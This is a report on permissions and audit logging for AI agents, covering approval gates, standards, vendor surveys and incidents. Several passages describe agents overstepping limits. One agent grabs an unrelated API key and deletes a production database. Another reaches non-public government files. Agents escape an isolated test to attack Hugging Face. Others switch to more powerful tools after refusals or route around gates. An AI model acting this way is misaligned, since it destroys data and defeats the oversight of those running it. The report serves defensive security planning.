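Other designs suggest that logging adds little delay. In *Governed MCP* (2026), writing a hash-chained entry took 0.73 microseconds, about a tenth as long as one of the gate's text checks. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a gate that keeps a hash-chained log of every tool call and reports that checking the policy took less than a millisecond in the company's internal tests.

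A gate can also block an action until it has been recorded. ZeroGate marks the pass as used and stores a receipt in a single database transaction, and it releases the request only if the transaction succeeds. No action can then pass through the gate without a receipt, but a database failure will also stop legitimate work. The receipt shows only that the gate permitted the action, so a crash immediately afterwards may leave a receipt for an email that the agent never sent.

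Combining enforcement and logging in one system has a drawback, because a call the system doesn't detect is neither blocked nor recorded. Aegis, for example, misses any call that goes around the software it monitors.

*Mandato* (2026) reduces this problem by placing a proxy between agents and their tools and configuring the tool servers to accept connections only from the proxy. An agent can't reach those servers without going through it, so the network layout determines what the log covers. This applies only to tools behind the proxy, and an agent that can run arbitrary programs may have other ways to act. Wang therefore recommends listing every route by which an agent can cause an effect, then comparing the gate's records with those of the systems the agent acts on.

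### Logging without the power to stop an agent

The opposite objection is that records are of little use without enforcement, because they only document harm. A July 2026 article on The Hacker News warns that visibility without enforcement creates "a dangerous kind of confidence", in which an organization's staff feel in control because they have a list of its agents. The article promotes a security vendor, Token Security, but the warning is reasonable, since logging an email an agent has sent doesn't recall it.

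How much a log can limit harm depends on how quickly someone acts on it and whether the harm is ongoing. Suppose the document agent emails a stranger one confidential folder every ten minutes until it has sent ten. If the first email triggers an alert and an administrator withdraws the agent's credential fifteen minutes later, the stranger gets two folders instead of ten. If the agent attaches all ten folders to the first email, the same response prevents none of the disclosure. The alert is also useless if nobody reads it, or if the person who reads it has no authority to withdraw the credential. Organizations that rely on logs therefore need to know how long they take to detect and respond to a problem.

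The objection also leaves out how much enforcement relies on records. The Hacker News article itself says a security team must know, among other things, what an agent has done, who owns it and what it can reach before the team can write sensible rules. Nian and colleagues add that blocking doesn't remove the need for an audit. Someone may need to explain why the gate blocked one action, trace another that it allowed, or find out who overrode the gate.

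Some systems can delay an action's effect until someone or something has used the record to decide whether to allow it. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a gate that can only release or refuse an action has to decide immediately, often without knowing enough, so it will refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. Kairos can also hold the effect while the agent continues. It makes the agent's file changes on a copy that only the agent can see and later applies or discards them, and it can hold outgoing requests too. For the document agent, this would give a lawyer time to check what the agent had read before its email left the firm. Holding is less useful when the agent needs an outside reply before it can take its next step.

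### Whether to log first or restrict first

An organization that has neither good logs nor narrow permissions has to choose which to work on first. If it starts with logging, the agent works as before while a gate records what it would have blocked. Wang calls this a shadow deployment, and Noyan describes a similar "observe-only" mode. It can reveal missing connections between the gate and the agent's tools, badly written rules, and legitimate tasks that a rule would have stopped. It doesn't disrupt work, but it doesn't prevent harm either, and Wang notes that it can't show that the gate would have prevented an effect.

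Restricting first means removing permissions or turning on the gate immediately. This reduces the possible harm from the first day, but the organization may remove a permission the agent needs.

The better order depends on the permission. For the document agent, a firm might decide as follows.

| Permission | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or edit audit logs | Restriction | None of the agent's tasks needs it, and misuse would destroy evidence |
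| Email addresses other than the client's | Restriction | The firm can't take back a sent email |
| Open other clients' folders | Restriction | The task names the matter, and the firm can't undo a disclosure |
| Read the firm's standard templates | Logging | The templates aren't sensitive, and nobody knows which ones the agent uses |
| Reorganize drafts in the matter folder | Logging | The firm can restore earlier versions |

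A firm should start by restricting a permission when misuse would be serious or irreversible, or when the agent plainly doesn't need it. It should start with logging when the agent's needs are unclear, mistakes are easy to correct, and people already depend on the agent's work. Restriction usually suits a new agent because there is no existing work to disrupt, and the firm can add permissions as tasks require them.

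The hardest case is a permission that is dangerous but possibly necessary, such as administrator access for an agent that repairs servers. Observing the agent for a month would leave the danger in place, and removing the permission might prolong an outage. Requiring a person to approve each use is a reasonable compromise, since it limits the risk and records how often the agent needs the permission. It works only if requests are rare enough for people to consider them properly.

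Whether an organization starts with restrictions or logging, it should add the other soon. If it restricts first, it should log refusals from the start, or it won't know which legitimate tasks it has blocked. If it logs first, it should set a date for turning on enforcement, because logging alone would leave the agent's permissions in place indefinitely.

A firm also can't fully predict from a period of observation what will happen when the gate starts blocking calls. In the tool-choice experiments, some models responded to an error by switching to a more powerful tool, and an agent may respond to a refusal the same way. The firm could enforce the new rules on a small share of tasks first and watch what the agent does after each refusal.

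Wang recommends testing the whole arrangement before relying on it, because changing a setting from "observe" to "block" does not close routes that bypass the gate. The operator should try to call the mail service directly with the agent's own credential, and should also switch off the gate and check that no other program can send the email. An emergency route around the gate can be legitimate, but it needs separate authorization and a record of each use. If the system allows every action when the gate fails, an attacker can remove the control by crashing the gate.

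## What laws, standards and official guidance require

A regulator or client may require an organization to follow outside laws, standards or guidance on its agents' permissions and logs. Few of these documents are binding. The EU AI Act is law but covers only some agents, and the main US catalogue of security controls binds federal agencies. The rest are advice or drafts.

### The Five Eyes guidance

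The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The agencies belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and is not binding.

Its broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the law firm's document agent, which works on confidential files. A firm that deploys one anyway can still use the other recommendations as a checklist.

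On permissions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting each agent to the exact resources, operations and periods it needs, with credentials that expire when the job ends. They recommend that a central policy service check identity and authorization on every request, so that agents don't keep relying on authorization granted at start-up. Each agent should also supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges. Operators should keep a registry of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any unlisted agent. These checks make it harder to improve a score by leaving an agent out of the inventory.

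The agencies recommend logging agents' use of tools, with the results in a form people can read, and logging every change to an identity or privilege. They also recommend running agents in separate environments with no write access to logs, and having a person review any request to delete logs before it takes effect. Either measure would have protected the firewall logs in the agencies' software-update scenario. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs, which can expose missing entries.

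Some of this is easy to audit, such as whether an agent can write to its own log. But the agencies ask for "comprehensive" logs and "regular" audits without defining either word, and they give no figure for acceptable excess privilege or missing records. Instead, they tell organizations to classify actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility and apply appropriate safeguards.

### The EU AI Act

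Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and letting the organization that uses it monitor its operation. The Act lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification.

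Articles 19 and 26 require providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) and deployers (the organizations that use it) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This is the Act's only number for logs, and the Act sets no minimum share of actions that must be logged. A deployer could therefore meet the six-month requirement with a log that never included half of the agent's actions.

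Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A log full of approvals isn't evidence that they can do either.

The Act has no separate category for agents, so whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, and that product needs a third-party safety assessment. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant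 risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

The document agent is probably not high-risk, because the Annex III entry on justice concerns courts and dispute resolution, not a private firm's work for its clients. If the firm gave the same agent a folder of job applications and asked it to rank the candidates, that use would be high-risk. The firm might also take on the provider's duties, since under the Act anyone who repurposes a system in a way that makes it high-risk counts as its provider. With a general-purpose agent, a new instruction and a new folder might be enough to count as repurposing.

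None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set dates of 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which Zhao cites, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

No article of the EU AI Act requires an agent to hold only the permissions its task needs. The closest is Article 15, which requires cybersecurity measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks. A regulator might well decide that a high-risk agent with access to every file in the company does not meet this general requirement.

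### The logging standards behind the Act

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Under the Act, regulators presume that a provider following a harmonised European standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

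Two standards on logging are close to completion. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 contains the technical specification, while the European prEN 18229-1 builds on it and adds an annex that maps its clauses to the Act. The presumption of conformity comes from this annex.

According to the abstract on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 covers common logging capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model, and is designed for use with a risk management system. This suggests that each organization's risk assessment will determine much of what it logs. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version of the same text on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

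In June 2026, Smith reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment. By late September, according to Zhao, the international standard had been at stage 50.20, the vote on the final draft, since 28 August, and the European one was "under approval". Neither public summary mentions a minimum level of coverage. The final texts could still set one, but that seems unlikely for a standard built around each organization's risk assessment.

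### The IETF draft on agent identity

The IETF aims its work at software makers and the organizations that run their software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards such as OAuth can identify agents and control their access. A working group has adopted the draft, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims, dated September 2026, has replaced the July version but is still a work in progress. Zhao notes that a "MUST" in such a draft is a requirement for implementations of that draft and creates no legal duty.

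Kasselman and colleagues use firmer language for records than for permissions. In IETF documents, "SHOULD" permits exceptions for good reason and "MUST" does not. Agents SHOULD request only the minimum scopes a task needs, but organizations MUST keep durable, tamper-evident logs of authorization decisions. Each entry MUST record at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it is acting for, if there is one
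- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any assessment of the agent's software, environment or risk that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedy, and its cause

This list is the closest any of these texts comes to setting a measurable level for agents' logs. An auditor can check whether each entry has the seven items and calculate record fidelity from the results. However, the list omits the action's arguments, such as an email's recipient, which is the gap Zhao pointed out.

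A separate proposal submitted to the IETF would narrow this gap. It ties the authorization record to the exact request approved, and then to a hash of the request sent. An auditor could then detect whether an agent changed an email's recipient after approval, but would still need a copy of the request to learn who the recipient was, because a hash does not reveal the address. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses the records that agents leave when they delegate work to one another. Both proposals come from individuals, and the IETF has not endorsed either.

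Several firm rules on permissions concern credentials. Every credential must have an expiry time, and the language model must never have access to credentials, since a planted instruction could lead it to disclose them. Once someone revokes access, services must stop relying on cached decisions. These rules limit how long access lasts and who can steal it more than how much access an agent gets. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the user's request into permissions, but they leave the method out of scope. That translation is the hardest part of least privilege for an open-ended task. They also let each deployment decide the content of its access policy and the criteria for compliance.

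### NIST's controls and current drafts

US federal agencies must apply the catalogue of controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) to most of their systems, and many companies use it voluntarily. The catalogue predates today's agents but covers them without amendment, because its least-privilege control, AC-6, applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". AC-6 allows only the access necessary for assigned tasks. Its enhancements call for periodic reviews of whether people still need their privileges and for logging the use of privileged functions.

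Audit control AU-2 requires the organization to choose which types of events to log. AU-3 requires each record to establish what happened, when and where, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. The basic control doesn't name fields such as a tool call's arguments, but an organization can add them. AU-9 requires the organization to protect logs from unauthorized access, changes and deletion.

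Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks, called organization-defined parameters, for values such as how often to review privileges or how long to keep logs. The organization has to fill in each blank, and an assessor can then test whether the organization kept to the value it chose. None of the blanks in AC-6 or AU-2 is for a maximum share of excess permissions or a minimum share of logged actions.

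NIST's newer documents don't supply those figures either. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues on agent identity and authorization asks for comments and sets no requirements. A July 2026 draft on public documentation for AI, NIST AI 300-1, covers models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work. Zhao points out that the draft's templates therefore have no defined place for an agent's approval gate, even though the gate may determine whether an action takes effect. An August draft on evaluation, NIST AI 200-2, warns that benchmarks often measure proxies, so turning a benchmark score into a limit calls for caution.

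### OWASP's list as a measuring tool

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a voluntary list of risks and remedies. Its second and third entries cover tool misuse and abuse of identity and privilege. It recommends least privilege for tools as well as least agency, and it recommends logging tool-call arguments, which the IETF's minimum leaves out.

Zhao tested whether rules based on OWASP's guidance could detect excess privilege automatically. CatchBench, a benchmark that Zhao helped create, contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources, each labeled by whether it grants more privilege than the task needs. Zhao combined five rules that cite OWASP guidance and compared them with a baseline rule that flags every configuration. Zhao scored both using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

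Overall, the OWASP-based rules scored 0.654 and the trivial rule scored 0.601. Across the six individual sources, the OWASP-based rules scored from 0.411 to 0.961, and did slightly worse than flagging everything on two of them. The highest score may reflect how the data was built, because a rule that uses only the order in which a configuration declares its tools scores a perfect 1.0 on that source.

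The labels are uncertain too. A language model supplied them for three sources, and for another they came from subtracting the permissions an agent used from those it declared, which assumes the agent needed exactly the permissions it used. The results show that these rules shouldn't be used to certify an agent's permissions from its configuration, though they don't show that OWASP's advice is bad.

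### How the texts compare

| Text | Whom it binds | Permissions | Records | Numerical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Nobody | Minimum scope, checked at each request | Tool use and privilege changes, in logs agents can't write to | None |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No explicit least-privilege duty | Automatic recording of relevant events | Six months' retention |
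| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 (drafts) | Nobody directly, though following a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity | Outside their logging scope | Logging capabilities and requirements | None in the public summaries |
| IETF agent-identity draft | Those who choose to implement it | Minimum scopes (SHOULD), expiring credentials (MUST) | Tamper-evident logs of authorization decisions | Seven minimum items per entry, but no coverage rate |
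| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | Only the access assigned tasks need | Event types the organization selects, with six basic facts each | Blanks for review frequency and retention |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Nobody | Least privilege and least agency | Tool calls with their arguments | None |

### Fixed thresholds or risk-based ones

None of the published texts sets a numerical limit on excess privilege or a minimum action coverage rate. However, a rule that an agent may hold only the permissions its task needs implies a limit of zero excess, and an instruction to log every tool call implies 100% coverage. An organization can seldom prove that it has met either level, so in practice it decides for itself how far short it may fall.

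The main argument for fixed thresholds is that they would make audit results comparable. Under the IETF draft, an auditor judges an agent against the deployment's own policy. Two firms could run identical agents, one with access to a single folder and the other with access to every folder, and both could comply because their policies differ. A client choosing between the firms would learn little from either result. A common limit would also let a regulator act on a breach before anyone came to harm.

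A percentage gives every action or permission equal weight. A log that covers 99% of an agent's 100,000 actions in a year could still omit all 500 emails it sent, and a 10% limit on excess permissions could still leave the agent with an unnecessary permission to delete the client database.

There is also no good evidence for choosing a threshold. Nobody has published coverage rates for a large set of deployed agents, and a firm can change its excess score by splitting or merging permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that current methods of evaluating agents' security can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. A threshold set today would mostly be a guess, and firms would then work to meet it.

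Risk-based rules put the strictest controls where a mistake would do the most damage. Kasselman and colleagues leave policy to each deployment because it depends on local risks, regulation and operations. They are right that it does, but this leaves the organization that benefits from giving its agent wide access to assess the risk. The least-privilege control in SP 800-53, for example, is part of the baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems but not the one for low-impact systems, so an agency that underrates a system's impact may never apply it.

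The best fixed rules for now are probably ones without percentages. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that deployers not let agents use administrator privileges, and the Five Eyes advice is to deny agents write access to logs. An assessor can check either rule without counting anything. Both need a procedure for exceptions, since an agent that repairs servers may occasionally need administrator access.

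The fixed rule for coverage would require a complete record of irreversible actions, such as payments and external emails. Regulators could make this rule testable by adopting Zhao's proposal. Each deployment would name a second system to record each class of consequential action, such as a mail gateway for emails, and would routinely compare the two sets of records.

For everything else, regulators could follow SP 800-53, which leaves some values blank for each organization to fill in. An organization would have to commit in advance to a maximum level of excess privilege and a minimum rate of logging coverage for each class of action, and publish both with its counting method. Once enough organizations had reported comparable figures, a regulator could replace those values with its own for a particular sector.

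## What surveys and incidents show about current practice

Organizations have yet to report comparable figures. Most of the evidence on current practice comes from surveys in which IT and security managers describe their own controls. The rest is one vendor's data from its customers' systems, a scan of open-source code, and a few serious incidents. Companies that sell security products sponsored or published all the surveys discussed here, and they gain if readers conclude that agents are poorly controlled.

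### Confidence and practice

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. The respondents worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to TechInformed, 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but 33% said new agents received only the access their task required. Another 38% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. The rest rarely or never reviewed such access, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

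A manager could consistently give both answers if, for example, the firm reviews broad access every month and the manager believes the reviews have removed any excess. But regular reviews can't explain all the confidence. About 29% of respondents worked at organizations that rarely or never reviewed the access, and only 6% of the whole sample did not express confidence, so at least 23% were confident about access that their organizations did not regularly review.

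The size of the gap depends heavily on whether it counts people who were only "somewhat" confident. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* puts the "very confident" group at 48.5%, which is 16 points above the share that provisioned least privilege. Including the "somewhat" confident group gives the headline gap of 61 points.

EMA also asked when organizations check an agent's authorization. Only 34% did so when the agent attempted a specific action, while 38% relied on periodic policy reviews and 21% on the agent's standing permissions. Most of these organizations therefore reported practices that fall short of complete mediation.

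Illumio, another security company, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Help Net Security, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The respondents came from 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

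Part of the gap in Illumio's survey comes from differences between the questions. A firm that logs all but one of its agents' tools could truthfully say that it has visibility but can't audit every action. The 49% may also be too high, because a manager who sees only the agent's own log can't tell whether actions are missing from it.

Illumio's respondents also named their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the least common choice, while guardrails built into the AI itself ranked near the top. Some of the other organizations may also have such a definition but rely more on other controls. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says organizations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

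Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, found a similar pattern in its *State of Cloud Security Report 2026*. According to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), 97% of organizations were at least somewhat confident that they could carry out a strategy to secure their AI applications and supply chain, but only 36% could monitor AI behavior in production. Nearly three-quarters let agents modify code, production environments or the settings of the pipelines that build and release software, so some organizations grant these permissions without that monitoring.

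### Borrowed identities and lingering access

The most detailed figures on identity come from a Cloud Security Alliance survey with 228 responses, conducted in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how organizations represent an agent when it acts. Respondents could give several answers:

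- 52% used an identity belonging to an application or workload
- 43% used a shared or generic service account
- 36% gave the agent its own identity
- 31% let it act under a human user's identity
- 12% were unsure

Shared accounts and human identities can both widen an agent's access and hide its actions in the logs.

According to Baron's summary, 68% of organizations "cannot clearly distinguish" human activity from agent activity. That figure includes every respondent who did not say they could distinguish the two *very* clearly, so the underlying result is milder than the summary suggests. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the context or person that started them, though only 25% agreed strongly.

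Among respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, but the statement was about agents in general, so a respondent could agree and still believe that their own organization's agents have the right permissions. When asked more specifically what usually determines an agent's access, only 18% said the agent's own permissions, while 23% said the permissions of the person making the request.

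The *AI Adoption in Practice 2026* report from Nudge Security, which monitors the AI tools that employees adopt, uses anonymized data that the company's software collects automatically from customers' systems. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* reports that the median organization with any agents had seven, and about 44% had more than 10. More than half ran agents on at least two platforms, each of which may have its own console and permission settings for the security team to check.

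Nudge found that agents often work through the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who set them up. The logs then show the employee's name, and the agent may keep its access after that employee changes roles. This supports the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that agents borrow identities, although "often" is too vague to compare with the 31% figure. Nudge's telemetry covers only its customers and the connections its software can detect. It can show that an agent holds a permission but not whether the agent's task needs it.

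Agents also tend to keep their access after the work is done. 1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and other credentials, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 40% of developers grant agents persistent access to systems and secrets, and agents at about four in ten organizations reach data they weren't approved to access.

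Delinea (2026), an identity security company, published a larger survey in September. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles* reports a sample of 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees, from firms with at least 500 people in eight countries. Among the leaders, 99.7% said their organization had a formal policy on what data AI could access, but only 51% of organizations checked access against that policy in real time. In about half of cases, the organization let an agent act with the rights of the person who launched it. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

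Most of the employees knew they needed formal approval to connect AI tools to company systems, but 76% said they had bypassed it at some point, which suggests that a written policy may have little effect. An earlier Delinea survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers found that 90% of organizations pressure security teams to loosen identity controls for AI projects.

### What vendors' surveys can show

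Five of the surveys asked some version of whether an organization could work out afterwards what its agents had done.

| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence | Could not easily and completely produce a record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days | 46% |
| Illumio | Can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Have been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions | 40% |
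| Cloud Security Alliance for Aembit | Agree that they can trace an agent's actions to the context or person that started them | 69% |
| Delinea | Can always trace AI access to sensitive data to the person who authorized it | 36% |

These figures describe different abilities. Palo Alto's 40% includes only organizations that have failed at least once, so it excludes any that never tried to reconstruct anything. Delinea asked about who granted access, which an organization might know without any record of how the agent used it. None of these figures is an action coverage rate, because nobody compared the organizations' logs with an independent record.

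Wording also affects answers about permissions. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 17% of respondents were very confident that their agents had clearly defined identities and appropriately scoped access, and 40% were moderately confident. When EMA asked a similar question, 48.5% were very confident. The Alliance's question also covered identities, its respondents came from organizations of all sizes, and its survey ran months before EMA published its results. Any of these could explain part of the difference.

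Estimates of how often things go wrong vary even more. EMA found that 65% of organizations had an agent act outside its intended scope or authorized access, with 29% reporting a measurable impact and 36% catching a near miss. In Delinea's survey, 87% of respondents had a confirmed or suspected case of AI tools reaching sensitive data beyond their scope. About three-quarters of that group, or roughly 65% of all respondents, had confirmed a case. The vendor Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers, and 95% linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year.

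The Trellix figure is less alarming than it sounds, because people accounted for most insider incidents. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that AI and other autonomous systems accounted for 28% of these incidents on average. Carelessness by employees and other trusted users accounted for 43%, and deliberate abuse by the same group for 29%.

Survey respondents also can't report agents they don't know about. In Palo Alto's survey, 43% of organizations had found agents or automated workflows running without security approval in the previous year. A second Cloud Security Alliance survey, funded by Token Security and with 418 responses, found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises. A manager who believes every agent is properly restricted may be thinking only of the agents on an official list.

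News coverage has misreported some survey results. EMA's 33% is a share of respondents, but *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) presents it as a share of agents. An organization with 5,000 agents counts the same as one with five, so the survey can't show what fraction of agents has least privilege. The 29% with a measurable impact must be a share of the whole sample, as TechInformed treats it, because 29% and 36% add up to 65%. IT Brew describes it as a share of the 65%.

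The gap between confidence and practice is better supported than any of these percentages. The same people answered both questions in each survey, so the gap can't come from comparing one group's confidence with another group's weak controls. It also appears in surveys with different sponsors and wordings. Sampling error is far too small to explain it. If EMA had drawn its 202 respondents at random, the margin of error on the 33% would be about 6.5 points either way.

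Survey respondents are also more credible when they admit to lacking a control than when they claim to have one. Security managers have some reason to exaggerate how well they control agents and less reason to report a gap that doesn't exist, although one who wants a bigger budget might do so. If respondents overstated their controls, actual practice is worse than the surveys suggest.

The size of the gap is much less certain. Sponsors choose which pairs of answers to publicize, and often compare a broad question about confidence with a strict one about practice. The surveys support the conclusion that many organizations trust controls they have not checked, but they don't measure how much excess privilege those organizations' agents have. The often-quoted 1% and 99.8% permission figures don't measure this either, because neither concerns AI agents.

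### Flaws in open-source agents

Examining an agent's code avoids relying on what managers believe about it. Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scanner, Agent Audit, analyzes source code and configuration files without running the agent. It produced 617 findings and classified 269 (44%) as critical.

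About 64% of the findings involved tools that accept input from the model without validating it. This is partly a permissions problem, because a file-reading tool that accepts any path lets the agent read every file the tool's credential can access, even if the developer intended narrower access. Limiting the arguments that tools accept would close many of these gaps.

The scan did not measure logging. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it measured security and did not measure auditability directly, but argue that projects with basic security flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible for some flaws, because an attacker who can run commands through a tool may be able to alter the log. But a project could validate its inputs badly and still log every call. The earlier review of 16 frameworks is more direct evidence about logs, because Dai and colleagues looked for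 records that an outsider could check and found none.

A static scan can flag code that is harmless in practice, so the 617 findings are not a lower bound on the number of real flaws, although Nian and colleagues call the result a conservative lower bound. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The six well-known projects scanned also can't represent the agents that companies build for themselves or buy.

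### How quickly organizations notice

Slow detection limits how much harm a log can prevent. Trellix's respondents said it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. In EMA's survey, 32% had automated tools that could catch and stop an out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 55% could notice one within hours but had to contain it manually, and 4% mainly found out from customers, partners or other outsiders.

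Delinea's respondents reported slower detection. Only 19% detected their most recent out-of-scope access as it happened, and detection often took a day or longer. Delinea asked about a specific past event, which may produce more realistic answers than asking what an organization could do. Stopping an agent after detection takes more time. Palo Alto's respondents needed an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, API keys or pipeline secrets, partly because other services may depend on the same credential.

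These times are all estimates from memory, and they exclude incidents that were never detected. They are still long enough to show that many organizations can't rely on a person to read a log and step in before an agent finishes.

### What permissions and logs would have changed

An incident at a company called PocketOS in April 2026 shows how little time there can be to stop an agent. According to Clubic, which draws on Delinea's report, a coding agent was working in a test environment when it encountered a credential error. It found an API key unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds.

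Tighter permissions would almost certainly have changed the outcome. The agent's task did not require access to production, so the company could have withheld production keys from it. A key without permission to delete databases would also have worked, and separate credentials for the backups would at least have made recovery possible. An instruction to use only the assigned credential would have protected less, because some models respond to an error by switching to a more powerful tool.

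More detailed logs could not have prevented the deletion, because nobody can read an alert and revoke a key in nine seconds. They could have helped the company establish where the agent found the key and which other systems the key gave access to. Clubic does not describe the surviving records or report when the company discovered the deletion.

In June, an AI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian Government Medicare statistics portal, including files that were not public, according to Help Net Security. Nobody is believed to have obtained personal medical information.

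The agent's task required only published statistics, so its access to the other files was clearly excessive. But its operator might not have been able to prevent that access by restricting which websites it could visit, because a research agent could have a good reason to open a government statistics portal, and a rule that allowed the portal's address would have allowed the visit. The portal could enforce the limit more reliably because it held the files and could refuse requests for them.

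Better records could affect how much anyone can establish about the access afterwards, though they would not have stopped it. A complete log at the portal would show which files the portal had sent, and so whether any contained personal information. Without one, investigators would have to infer this from what the portal stored. Help Net Security's brief account does not identify the credential the agent used, the logs investigators had, or how long the access went unnoticed.

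The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved far more agents. They escaped a controlled OpenAI test, run with reduced safeguards, and compromised Hugging Face's production infrastructure. In an August 2026 report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

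The agents had no legitimate need for access to Hugging Face's production systems, and OpenAI's test was supposed to keep them out, so a stricter written policy would not have helped. Their effective permissions were wider than intended, and only a stronger boundary, tested before the agents ran, could have prevented this. The incident is also a reason not to calculate excess privilege from configuration files alone, because a list of granted permissions would not have included the access the agents gained by escaping.

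Records made it possible to reconstruct much of the attack, as METR's counts show, but did not lead to quick identification of its source. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

More detailed logs might have shortened the week, but a live alert would probably have helped more. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should not exchange any messages, so even a few would have been grounds to stop the test. That could have prevented the attack if the agents had communicated for long enough before it began and someone had the authority to shut them down immediately.

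Poor records did more obvious damage in a smaller case from 1Password's survey. A network administrator at a mid-sized company described a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential. The administrator said finding the cause "took forever" because the company had almost no audit trail for non-human accounts. A log of refused requests would have pointed to the credential quickly. Tighter permissions alone could have made such outages more common, because shorter-lived credentials expire more often and the company wasn't tracking the ones it had. The account is anonymous and nobody has verified it, but it describes a problem with missing records that the larger incidents don't show. An organization that can't see why its agents fail has a reason to give them permanent access.
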